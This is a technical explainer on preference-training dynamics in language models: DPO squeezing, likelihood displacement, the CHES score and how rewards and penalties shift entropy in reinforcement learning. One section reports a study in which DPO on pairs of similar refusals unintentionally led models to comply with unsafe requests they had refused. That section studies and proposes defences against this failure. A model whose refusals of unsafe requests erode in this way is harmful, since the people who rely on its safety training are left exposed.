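DPO reduces the weight on each pair as the preferred response pulls ahead, but this limits the penalty only weakly. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH with a common setting of DPO's strength parameter, β = 0.1. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 on average, and a drop of that size makes a response nearly 300 billion times less likely. The average lead of the preferred responses grew by 14.45. For a pair with exactly these values, the penalty in DPO's formula still has 38% of its original weight.

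### Fine-tuning on the rejected responses first

If squeezing comes from penalizing unlikely responses, making those responses more likely beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tried this by fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, as if both were good examples, and then running DPO. They compared it with a model that had the usual fine-tuning on preferred responses only, followed by the same DPO.

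The probabilities changed as predicted. The total probability of the top tokens dropped when DPO began, because the rejected responses now contained many of those tokens and DPO penalized them directly. This total ended lower than in the comparison model, and the probabilities of the other tracked responses fell more slowly.

They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku choose between the two models' answers to about 1,000 test questions. Both models were versions of Qwen1.5-1.8B trained on Anthropic-HH. The table shows how often the judges preferred the model trained on both kinds of response.

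| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO the new model was slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers, so a better start can't explain its later lead. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the starting probability of the rejected responses matters, but weaker evidence of how much. The judges differed widely, and the new model's 51.5% win rate after two epochs with Claude as judge is indistinguishable from a tie. The new model was also fine-tuned on twice as many texts, which may have helped in other ways.

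Ordinary DPO was still useful despite squeezing. After four epochs, the comparison model beat its pre-DPO version in 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 64% of those judged by Claude.

Ren considers the remedy reasonable when the rejected answer is only slightly worse than the preferred one, but warns that a rejected answer may contain harmful material and that DPO may not fully undo the effect of training on it. He suggests fine-tuning on a variety of acceptable answers instead, or removing the sensitive parts of the rejected answers before training on them.

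Mouiche and Bahi found the extra fine-tuning much less effective on Pythia-410M. Preferred responses fell by 12.2 units with it and 11.9 without it. But unrelated responses fell by 20.3 units instead of 27.6, so it seems to have reduced the squeeze without stopping it.

### Weakening the penalty as the response becomes unlikely

Mouiche and Bahi leave the fine-tuning alone and change the penalty. Their method multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a number between 0 and 1, which they call a gate:

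g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and s is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model currently gives to the response's tokens. When s is 20%, the gate is above 0.99 and the penalty is almost unchanged. The gate is 0.5 when s is 10%, and falls to about 0.007 when s is close to zero. A second version uses the response's least likely tokens instead of the average, and its gate never falls below about 0.44.

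The next table gives their results for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH as average changes in log-probability. It includes two existing alternatives to DPO. IPO trains for a fixed lead of the preferred response over the rejected one, instead of an ever larger lead, and Cal-DPO adds a separate target for each response.

| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated texts | Lead over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
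| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | +14.5 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | +8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | +7.8 |
| Gated DPO, average token | +1.2 | −1.4 | +8.5 |
| Gated DPO, least likely tokens | +1.3 | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The gate nearly eliminates the fall in the probability of unrelated texts and turns the preferred responses' loss into a small gain, but it also shrinks their lead over the rejected responses. Cal-DPO does almost as well without a gate, so limiting how far training pushes the rejected response down may matter more than how it does so. Reduced squeezing explains only part of the preferred responses' gain. DPO weakens its updates as the preferred response's lead grows, and a gated penalty slows that growth, so the preferred response receives a strong reward for longer.

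The exact sizes are uncertain. In the paper's tests of different gate settings, which used the same model and amount of training, ordinary DPO lowered the preferred responses by 4.8 units rather than 11.9. The unrelated texts also include scrambled words, and a model loses nothing useful when these become less likely.

Squeezing also varied between models. On Anthropic-HH, ordinary DPO lowered the preferred responses by 6.2 units in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size. LLaMA's rejected responses fell by only 0.9 units, so DPO had barely changed that model. With the gate, preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

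The evidence that the gate improves answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 favored the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates of 52% to 69%, but each comparison used only 30 prompts. The judges chose whichever answer was closer in meaning to a reference text. When asked to describe the sea, one DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than fifty times, and GPT-5.4 still preferred its answer to the gated model's, which was off topic.

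In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a similar weight on a much larger model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which takes images as well as text. With their method, the model scored 74.6% on MMMU, a test of image-based questions from many subjects, compared with 71.1% with ordinary DPO. They also changed the fine-tuning before DPO and used more of the model's own samples, so the weight may account for only part of the difference.

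### What squeezing does to unseen outputs

Squeezing lowers the probability of most unsampled outputs. If the weather model had also given some unsampled word a probability of one in a million, the thirty penalties on "purple" would cut it to about one in six million. This applies equally to a rare insult and a rare but excellent answer, because the fall depends on the word's probability and not on its quality.

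The output that gains probability is the one that was already most likely, and it may be a bad one. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why long DPO training can produce repetitive text. One of their models kept repeating "thank you for using me!" Their remedy made such loops less common but did not eliminate them.

The penalties made the model more confident in general, including in contexts that never occurred in training. When Ren repeated the measurement of top tokens after random strings of words, the most likely tokens again gained probability during DPO.

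Squeezing can raise the probability of an unseen response even if that probability is tiny. A long response made of the most likely token at every position may be improbable as a whole, yet squeezing can make each of its tokens more likely. On-policy training would eventually sample and grade such a response, but DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't sample new responses, so the response that gains the most probability may never be graded.

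## When the preferred answer also loses probability

Suppose DPO trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to one question. In experiments, "No" often becomes less likely and "Yes" becomes more likely, even though the update rewards "No" and penalizes "Never".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training reduces the preference loss but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls. The log-probability of the rejected responses falls even further, so the gap between the two still widens. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, for example because they give the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

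### Why the simplest case is a puzzle

Ren and Sutherland, who saw preferred responses lose probability in their DPO runs, suggested squeezing as the cause. This explanation fails when each response is a single token and the logits are free, because the reward and the penalty then cancel for every other logit. The update only raises the preferred token's logit by some amount d and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount. For a small step, this gives:

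Δ log p(preferred) = d × (1 − p(preferred) + p(rejected))

Δ log p(any other token) = d × (p(rejected) − p(preferred))

The first expression is never negative, so the preferred token can't lose probability. Suppose the preferred token, "No", has 85% probability, "Yes" has 10% and "Never" has 5%. A step with d = 0.1 raises "No" to 86.6% and lowers "Yes" to 9.2% and "Never" to 4.2%.

Razin and colleagues prove the same result for a model in which only the last layer is trained, the setting in which Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect. Something other than squeezing must therefore lower the probability of "No". Squeezing may still contribute in longer responses, where the cancellation is incomplete.

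### Experiments with a single prompt

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues reduced DPO to one prompt and one pair of tokens. They used prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model must agree or disagree with, and assigned each prompt a preferred and a rejected one-word answer. They fine-tuned three small open models on the preferred answers for one epoch and then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the average of ten runs, each with a different prompt, measured when the preferred token had lost the most probability.

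| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 96% → 27% | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space, variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 99% → 77% | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 65% → 44% | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 99% → 3% | variants of "yes" |
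| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 98% → 39% | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The preferred answer's probability fell by between 21 and 96 percentage points. The largest fall was harmless because Llama-3-8B moved probability from "Yes" to tokens that give the same answer, such as "yes" in lowercase or with a space in front. The displacement was catastrophic when the two answers were similar in meaning, as with "No" and "Never" or "Sure" and "Yes", because some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

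These runs show that displacement can occur without several of its proposed causes. *LeanPO* (2025), a paper on language models that take video as input, lists three from earlier work: limited model capacity, conflicting signals from different training examples, and a poor starting point from fine-tuning. A model with 8 billion parameters has ample capacity for one preference, and training on a single prompt leaves no other examples to conflict with it. Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had skipped the fine-tuning, and when they replaced DPO with IPO.

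### How shared embeddings move probability

A real model computes each token's logit from two lists of numbers instead of storing a separate logit for every token in every context. The network turns the text so far into one long list, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, its unembedding. The token's logit is the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results.

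DPO changes both kinds of list. The change in the unembeddings has the same effect as the free-logit update and can only raise the preferred token. The change in the hidden embedding affects every token, because all the logits depend on it. It moves the hidden embedding in the direction W(preferred) − W(rejected), where W stands for a token's unembedding. Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability of any token z outside the pair then changes at a rate proportional to:

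W(z) · (W(preferred) − W(rejected)) + c

The formula has no term for the quality of an answer. Because c is the same for all these tokens, the ones that gain most are those whose unembeddings align best with the difference between the preferred and the rejected unembedding.

A toy model with two-entry unembeddings shows how this can favor "Yes". The first entry measures how negative a word is, and the second measures how common it is. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which points away from negativity. The dot product of this difference is 2 with "Yes", 0 with "No" and −2 with "Never". The next table compares the free-logit step from above with a step that moves only the hidden embedding, by 0.1 times this difference.

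| | "No" | "Yes" | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Free logits | 86.6% | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| Hidden embedding only | 83.9% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

Moving the hidden embedding doesn't change the logit of "No", but it raises the logit of "Yes", so the probability of "No" falls. Both steps increase the ratio of the probability of "No" to that of "Never" from 17 to about 21, so they reduce the DPO loss by exactly the same amount, even though one raises the probability of "No" and the other lowers it.

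"No" and "Never" share most of their meaning. Subtracting the unembedding of "Never" from that of "No" removes the shared part, and what remains may have little to do with "No". Razin and colleagues often found that this kind of difference had a large component orthogonal to the preferred token's unembedding, which helps explain why probability can go to unrelated or opposite words.

In a full update, the change in the unembeddings raises the preferred token's probability, so the token loses probability only if the change in the hidden embedding lowers it by more. The theorem describes the rate of change at one instant. It also treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter, whereas a network computes all of them from shared weights.

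*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a condition that doesn't depend on this simplification. Let g(+) and g(−) be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g(+) − g(−), so the preferred response loses probability exactly when:

g(+) · g(−) > |g(+)|²

The preferred response loses probability when its gradient overlaps with the rejected response's gradient by more than the squared length of its own. The paper calls this coupling "gradient entanglement". If the model is already almost certain of the preferred response, g(+) is short and a modest overlap is enough. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO can therefore make them more likely to lose probability during DPO, though this can also happen without fine-tuning.

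### Longer responses and the CHES score

A response has a hidden embedding at each token position. Razin and colleagues show that overlaps between the preferred response's hidden embeddings and those of the rejected response push the preferred response's probability down, while overlaps among its own embeddings push it up.

The size and sign of each contribution depend on the model's next-token probabilities, but in the models and datasets they checked, most contributions had the sign just described.

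Treating all these contributions as equally strong gives a simple measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H(+) · H(−) − |H(+)|²

H(+) is the sum of the hidden embeddings of the preferred response, and H(−) is the corresponding sum for the rejected response. The score has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. Calculating the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training.

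Razin and colleagues tested CHES on two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the severity of displacement perfectly in every model. Preferred responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses and the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone, did not predict displacement.

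The raw score also depends on length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings of different UltraFeedback responses were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. A normalized version divides by the response lengths to correct for this.

Training on one pair can also affect responses in other pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that DPO on one pair raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, as well as the preferred one itself. With many pairs, the updates affected related responses in other pairs, which the paper suggests is another cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues derive such an effect for one-token answers, where training on one prompt's pair can lower the probability of another prompt's preferred token, even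 if that token does not appear in the first pair.

Their theory predicts less about which long responses gain probability, because that depends on coefficients whose typical signs they could not determine. They therefore turned to a task in which a judge can easily sort the responses into good and bad.

### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. Both models already refused most such requests. Each model generated two responses to every request, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. The pairs were on-policy at the start, but DPO then trained on them as a fixed dataset.

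For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. DPO thus rewarded one refusal and penalized another, much as it had rewarded "No" and penalized "Never". The preferred refusals lost probability, and the models began to comply with requests that they had previously refused:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
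| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These rates are for the training requests. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model made little difference.

Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases, about as much as with the full dataset. When both samples were refusals, the harmful answer that gained probability was absent from the training data for that request. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct already complied with about a quarter of the requests before training, so the experiment doesn't show that an extremely rare behavior can become common.

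### Filtering the pairs or adding a supervised term

If similar pairs cause the damage, removing them should prevent it. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores and repeated the training. This time, refusal rates rose above their starting level instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more than that, refusal rates fell again.

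The pairs with low scores tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the pairs that show the contrast the developer cares about, and the judge's labels already identify those pairs. Training on a separate set of human-labeled responses from various models also avoided displacement.

The main alternative keeps all the pairs and changes the loss. It adds the ordinary fine-tuning objective for the preferred response:

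loss = DPO loss − λ × log π(y⁺ | x)

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, and λ sets the strength of the added supervised term. The supervised term contributes λ|g(+)|² to the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes. This is never negative, but it prevents displacement only if it outweighs DPO's downward push. That push weakens as the preferred response's margin over the rejected response grows, while λ stays constant, so the supervised term becomes relatively stronger during training.

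Pal and colleagues proposed a variant called DPO-Positive in 2024. Razin and colleagues describe its loss as giving the preferred response extra weight only while that response's log-probability is below its starting value. They prove that giving the preferred response more weight than the rejected one pushes the preferred response's probability up.

In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term stopped the refusal rates from falling, but filtering out the similar pairs raised them more. The supervised term protects the particular refusals in the dataset, but it leaves in the similar pairs, which continue to push the hidden embeddings in an unhelpful direction.

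However, filtering discards at least 85% of the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which still describes displacement as a critical issue for methods like DPO, tries to use the similar pairs instead of discarding them. It treats them as noisy comparisons that carry some local information about what people prefer, and doesn't train the model to widen the gap between the two responses in each pair. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps DPO's basic approach but places it inside a two-level optimization problem to counter displacement.

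### What the DPO loss leaves open

Embeddings explain which way the probability moves, but the loss has to allow the movement. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the DPO loss is:

−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Here π_ref is the frozen reference copy of the model. The loss changes only with the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. If both responses become a thousand times less likely, the loss stays the same, and the freed probability can go to any other response.

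Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a minimal example with three possible responses. The reference model assigns 50% probability to each of the first two and 0% to the third, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. Any model that never produces the second response and sometimes produces the first has the lowest possible loss. One such model produces the first response 10% of the time and the third, which is not in the training pair, 90% of the time.

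PPO, by contrast, would rule out the third response. This reinforcement learning algorithm scores the model's own samples with a reward model and penalizes moving away from the reference model. The penalty is infinite for a response to which the reference model assigns zero probability. In a language model, the penalty would be large but finite, because a softmax never assigns exactly zero probability.

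*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the example to any number of pairs that share no responses. If every response has its own free parameter, a model approaches the lowest possible loss whenever the probabilities of all the rejected responses go to zero and the preferred ones keep some probability, however little. Nearly all the probability can then lie on responses outside the dataset. Fisch and colleagues show that β, which developers often describe as the setting that keeps the model close to the reference, can slow the approach to these solutions but can't exclude them.

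These results show which end points the loss allows, but gradient descent does not necessarily reach the bad ones. If each response has its own independent logit and no response appears in more than one pair, training raises the logit of every preferred response and leaves those of unseen responses unchanged. The probability of unseen responses therefore always falls relative to that of preferred ones. Unseen responses can gain probability at the expense of preferred responses only if responses share parameters.

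Fisch and colleagues analyze a simple model with shared parameters, which draws every word independently from the same distribution. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "film", "was", "good" and "bad", each with a probability of 20%, and DPO trains it to prefer "the film was good" to "the film was bad". Both sentences share the first three words, so these cancel, and the update raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad". The preferred sentence starts at 0.16% and rises briefly to about 0.22%. But as "good" gains probability, "the", "film" and "was" lose it. When "good" reaches 70%, the preferred sentence has fallen to 0.06%, while "good good good good" has risen from 0.16% to 24%. DPO's loss has still fallen, because the preferred sentence is now about 54 times as likely as the rejected one.

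Actual language models take word order into account, so this example exaggerates the problem. Xu and colleagues tested small neural networks with eight prompts and eight responses, using preference data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 11% to 23%. The reward model for PPO also scored some of the uncovered responses too highly, but the penalty for moving away from the reference model kept PPO from favoring them.

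### Controlling responses outside the data

One remedy is to set a finite target for the gap that DPO keeps widening. Fisch and colleagues train a separate reward model, then train the language model until the gap within each pair matches the difference in reward. On a dataset of helpful conversations, their best version beat the fine-tuned starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, against 64.2% for ordinary DPO. The advantage was larger on summarization data that they had skewed so that shorter summaries won misleadingly often. However, the target still constrains only the gap within each pair, and their proof that the method finds the best model assumes that the training pairs cover all possible responses.

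*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) changes the measure of distance from the reference model used to derive DPO's loss. It looks for losses that are still easy to compute but don't drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response to zero.

Sampling offers more direct control. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to DPO, calculated on fresh samples from the model during training. If a response outside the dataset becomes much more likely than it was under the reference model, the model will begin to sample it, and the penalty then pushes its probability back down. The samples need no human labels or reward scores. Compared with ordinary DPO on a summarization task, this reduced the average divergence from the reference model from 44.9 to 27.1 in a model with 1.4 billion parameters,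 and from 69.0 to 49.0 in one with 2.8 billion. Win rates judged by GPT-4 also rose, from 42.2% to 46.4% for the smaller model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for the larger one.

The added penalty discourages all responses that were unlikely under the reference model, regardless of quality, including unseen responses that would be improvements.

### When the unseen response is the better one

If the best response is missing from the dataset, a model that learns to give it must take probability from other responses, including the preferred ones. Song and colleagues tested this with 100 possible responses, each described by 16 numerical features. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features. They generated 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50 responses and left the best response out. During DPO, the preferred responses lost probability while the unseen best response gained it. Reinforcement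 learning with a reward model had the same effect. In both cases, the model could learn from the comparisons which features people valued, and the best response had more of them.

The same mechanism raised the probability of "Yes" in the "No"/"Never" experiment. The update raises the probability of outputs that align with the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. That difference reflects quality in the synthetic case but not in the "No"/"Never" case.

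Song and colleagues then removed the shared features, so that learning about one response revealed nothing about another. They used 500 responses and drew pairs from only half of them. The average probability of the other half rose during DPO, although their rewards were random and could be arbitrarily bad. This rise must depend on details of the set-up, such as the starting probabilities or the optimizer. If each response had its own logit, all responses started equally likely, and training used plain gradient descent, the unseen responses would lose probability. Each update would raise one seen logit and lower another by the same amount, which increases the softmax denominator while leaving the unseen logits unchanged.

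Some evidence suggests that language models can also learn to exceed their preferred examples. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) applied DPO to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using pairs in which even the preferred response came from a model with about 3 billion. The resulting model scored an average of 0.4 points higher than one trained on the original Tülu 3 preference data, whose preferred responses were much better. When the preferred responses came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the trained model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 5.5 points, although the Llama model was worse at these problems than Tülu-3-8B-SFT. These scores don't measure whether the preferred responses lost probability, but they show that a model can improve by learning the difference between two weak answers. A fall in the preferred answer's probability therefore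 isn't in itself a sign of failure.

Displacement is riskier when few answers are acceptable. Razin and colleagues note that several groups found that models did worse at mathematics after DPO. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so most of the responses that could gain probability are wrong.

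## Whether penalties on a model's own samples preserve diversity

Reinforcement learning penalizes responses that the model has just written, so most of the penalized tokens are ones to which it gave high probability. Penalizing likely tokens tends to spread probability out, which suggests that this kind of training should keep a model's answers varied. Zhu and colleagues found that it did when they trained models only by penalizing wrong answers. Several later papers argue that penalties instead help to concentrate probability on a few dominant answers.

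### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, and sampled eight responses to each. In one version of the training, they rewarded the correct responses and ignored the wrong ones. In another, they penalized the wrong responses and ignored the correct ones. They compared both versions with GRPO and PPO, which learn from all the responses.

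The main measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model can have a high pass@256 even if it only occasionally answers each problem correctly. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
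| Rewards alone | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties alone | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Penalties with weak rewards | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training with penalties alone improved accuracy on MATH almost as much as GRPO did. It also left pass@256 unchanged, while training with rewards alone lowered it by nearly six points. The AIME results are weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems. The model solved 14 of them at least once before training and 16 after training with penalties alone.

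The second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues switched this mode off. Training with penalties alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and its pass@64 to 98.0%, close to the 94.5% and 97.8% it scores with the reasoning mode on. Training with rewards alone did not improve the model.

Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, followed a similar pattern. On held-out problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy dropped quickly with rewards alone and more slowly with GRPO and PPO. With penalties alone, it stayed close to its starting level.

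With penalties alone, performance declined when training ran for hundreds of steps. The variant in the last row of the table, which adds the rewards back at a tenth of their usual strength, avoided this decline and kept nearly all of the original model's pass@256 on MATH.

The paper's mathematical analysis differentiates p(a), but the loss used in training gives a rare token the full penalty, as GRPO's does. Clipping limited the penalties. Once a token's probability had fallen 20% below its value at sampling time, the loss stopped pushing it down until the next round of samples.

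### Why rewards alone and penalties alone differ

In theory, training on rewards alone and training on penalties alone should have the same effect on average. If a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the first is the policy gradient with a baseline of 0 and the second is the policy gradient with a baseline of 1. A fixed baseline doesn't change the expected update. Lowering the total probability of wrong answers also raises the total probability of correct answers by the same amount.

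The large differences in the table must therefore come from practical details, such as taking few samples, dividing by response length, and using each batch for several updates.

Training on rewards and training on penalties differ in which problems produce updates. When all eight responses to a problem are correct, training on rewards still raises their probability, though there is no mistake to correct. Over many rounds, this can make the model's answers less varied without making them more accurate. Training on penalties produces no update on these problems, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a safeguard against overfitting.

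When all eight responses are wrong, rewards have no effect, but penalties still change the model without any example of a correct answer. This suggests that penalties alone work best on problems the model can already solve fairly often, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B could on MATH.

### How the penalized token's probability affects entropy

The threshold determines which outputs gain probability from a penalty, and a similar calculation gives the effect on entropy. For a small change in the logits, the change in entropy H is:

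ΔH = −Cov(log p, Δz)

Cov is the covariance, with each token weighted by its probability. Entropy falls if the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely tokens. Cui and colleagues (2025) derived this relationship in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* and found that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthened tokens the model already favored, so entropy kept falling.

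Suppose a long response contains 200 choices like the one in the weather example, each with options at 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. The entropy of each choice is 0.93. The next table shows the effect of penalizing the whole response with η|A| = 0.1 when each choice has its own free logits.

| Option the model chose | Change in entropy per penalty | Average number of times chosen | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
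| 60% | +0.0138 | 120 | +1.65 |
| 30% | −0.0196 | 60 | −1.18 |
| 9% | −0.0247 | 18 | −0.44 |
| 1% | −0.0151 | 2 | −0.03 |

Penalties on the most likely option raise entropy, penalties on the other three lower it, and the changes add up to zero. The changes also cancel for any other starting distribution, so penalizing a model's own samples regardless of their quality leaves entropy unchanged on average when the training steps are small.

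The net effect therefore depends on which tokens the wrong responses contain. If the model's most likely step is the mistake, wrong responses contain likely tokens more often than usual, and penalizing them raises entropy. If the model makes mistakes mainly when it samples an unlikely token, the penalties lower entropy. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, entropy stayed near its starting level under penalties alone, which would be consistent with the two cases roughly balancing out. The calculation doesn't explain why entropy fell so much faster with rewards alone, since both methods have the same expected update.

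Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the role of token probability by changing the strength of updates for either the most likely or the least likely 20% of tokens, separately for correct and wrong responses. Stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy, while stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it. Stronger rewards had the opposite effects, and all four results agree with the formula.

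This removes much of the apparent conflict between the two claims. A long sampled response contains both likely and unlikely tokens, so some of its penalties spread probability out while others concentrate it.

Tang and colleagues used their finding to design a training method. Early in training, it strengthens the penalties on likely tokens in wrong responses and the rewards for unlikely tokens in correct ones. Across five benchmarks, three models trained with it scored on average 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The increases have to fade, because keeping them for too long can make performance collapse.

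### When penalties alone fail

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison between rewards and penalties on a different set of mathematics problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, penalties alone roughly matched but did not exceed DAPO's pass@32. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had already learned long reasoning through fine-tuning, penalties alone kept entropy high but made the reasoning worse.

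The result was worst for Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no fine-tuning for conversation or reasoning. Its training reward fluctuated without steadily improving, and it eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues think this happened because the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to others, including irrelevant ones.

That would be the reverse of squeezing. A penalty on a likely token raises the probability of each rare token only slightly, but small increases add up over a long response. If the chance of a nonsense token at each position rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one in a 5,000-token response rises from 0.5% to 39%. High entropy therefore doesn't always indicate useful variety. When trained with rewards alone, the same model instead began to guess answers without working through the problem.

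Penalties alone also did worse on open-ended questions. *EAPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on such questions and used another language model to judge the answers. In one set of results, the average score was 0.738 after training with rewards alone, 0.702 with penalties alone and 0.744 with both. Answers from models trained with penalties overlapped more with the reference texts, which *EAPO* interprets as a sign of greater diversity. Overlap with a reference does not measure diversity directly, so this result is hard to interpret.

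### Arguments that penalties cause collapse

*SPS* argues that penalties on unlikely responses squeeze probability towards the response the model would give if it always chose the most likely token. The proof in its appendix contains a sign error. Lowering one logit and leaving the others unchanged, as the proof does, makes every other output more likely by the same factor, but *SPS* concludes that nearly all of them become less likely. A real gradient step also raises the other logits, which causes the squeezing.

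The measurements in *SPS* suggest that squeezing is fairly mild in GRPO. The average log-probability of the responses formed from the most likely tokens rose from −124.3 to −122.4 on AIME 2024 problems and from −120.7 to −115.0 on AIME 2025. A similar measure rose by 50 units in Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, though the models and texts were different.

To counteract squeezing, *SPS* alternates reinforcement learning with short rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own responses, favoring the unlikely ones. Many of these responses are wrong, so the method resembles Ren and Sutherland's remedy of fine-tuning on rejected responses before DPO. The fine-tuning rounds used a learning rate a thousand times smaller than that of reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how they could have changed the model much.

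Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, describe a loop in which rewards and penalties both contribute to collapse. Rewards for one correct approach make the alternatives less likely. Penalties then raise the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities, so the rare ones gain almost nothing. Once an approach is so rare that the model no longer samples it, training can't reward it directly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the loss is irreversible.

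This argument starts from the same logit formula that Zhu and colleagues used to explain why penalties preserve diversity, but neither paper uses it to work out how the probabilities change. By the threshold, penalizing a dominant mistake raises the probability of even the rarest alternatives and can bring them back. If the mistake has 80% of the probability, thousands of other tokens share the rest, and η|A| = 0.1, each penalty raises a rare correct token's probability by about 1.6% of its current value. If the penalized token is itself unlikely and another token dominates, the rare alternative loses probability, as Wang and colleagues fear.

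Their claim that a reward always lowers every other token is also wrong, as the weather example showed.

Under their remedy, whenever training penalizes a token, it also raises the combined probability of the original model's eight most likely tokens at that position, excluding the penalized one. An update can therefore restore an alternative that earlier training had suppressed, but only if it was among the original model's top eight.

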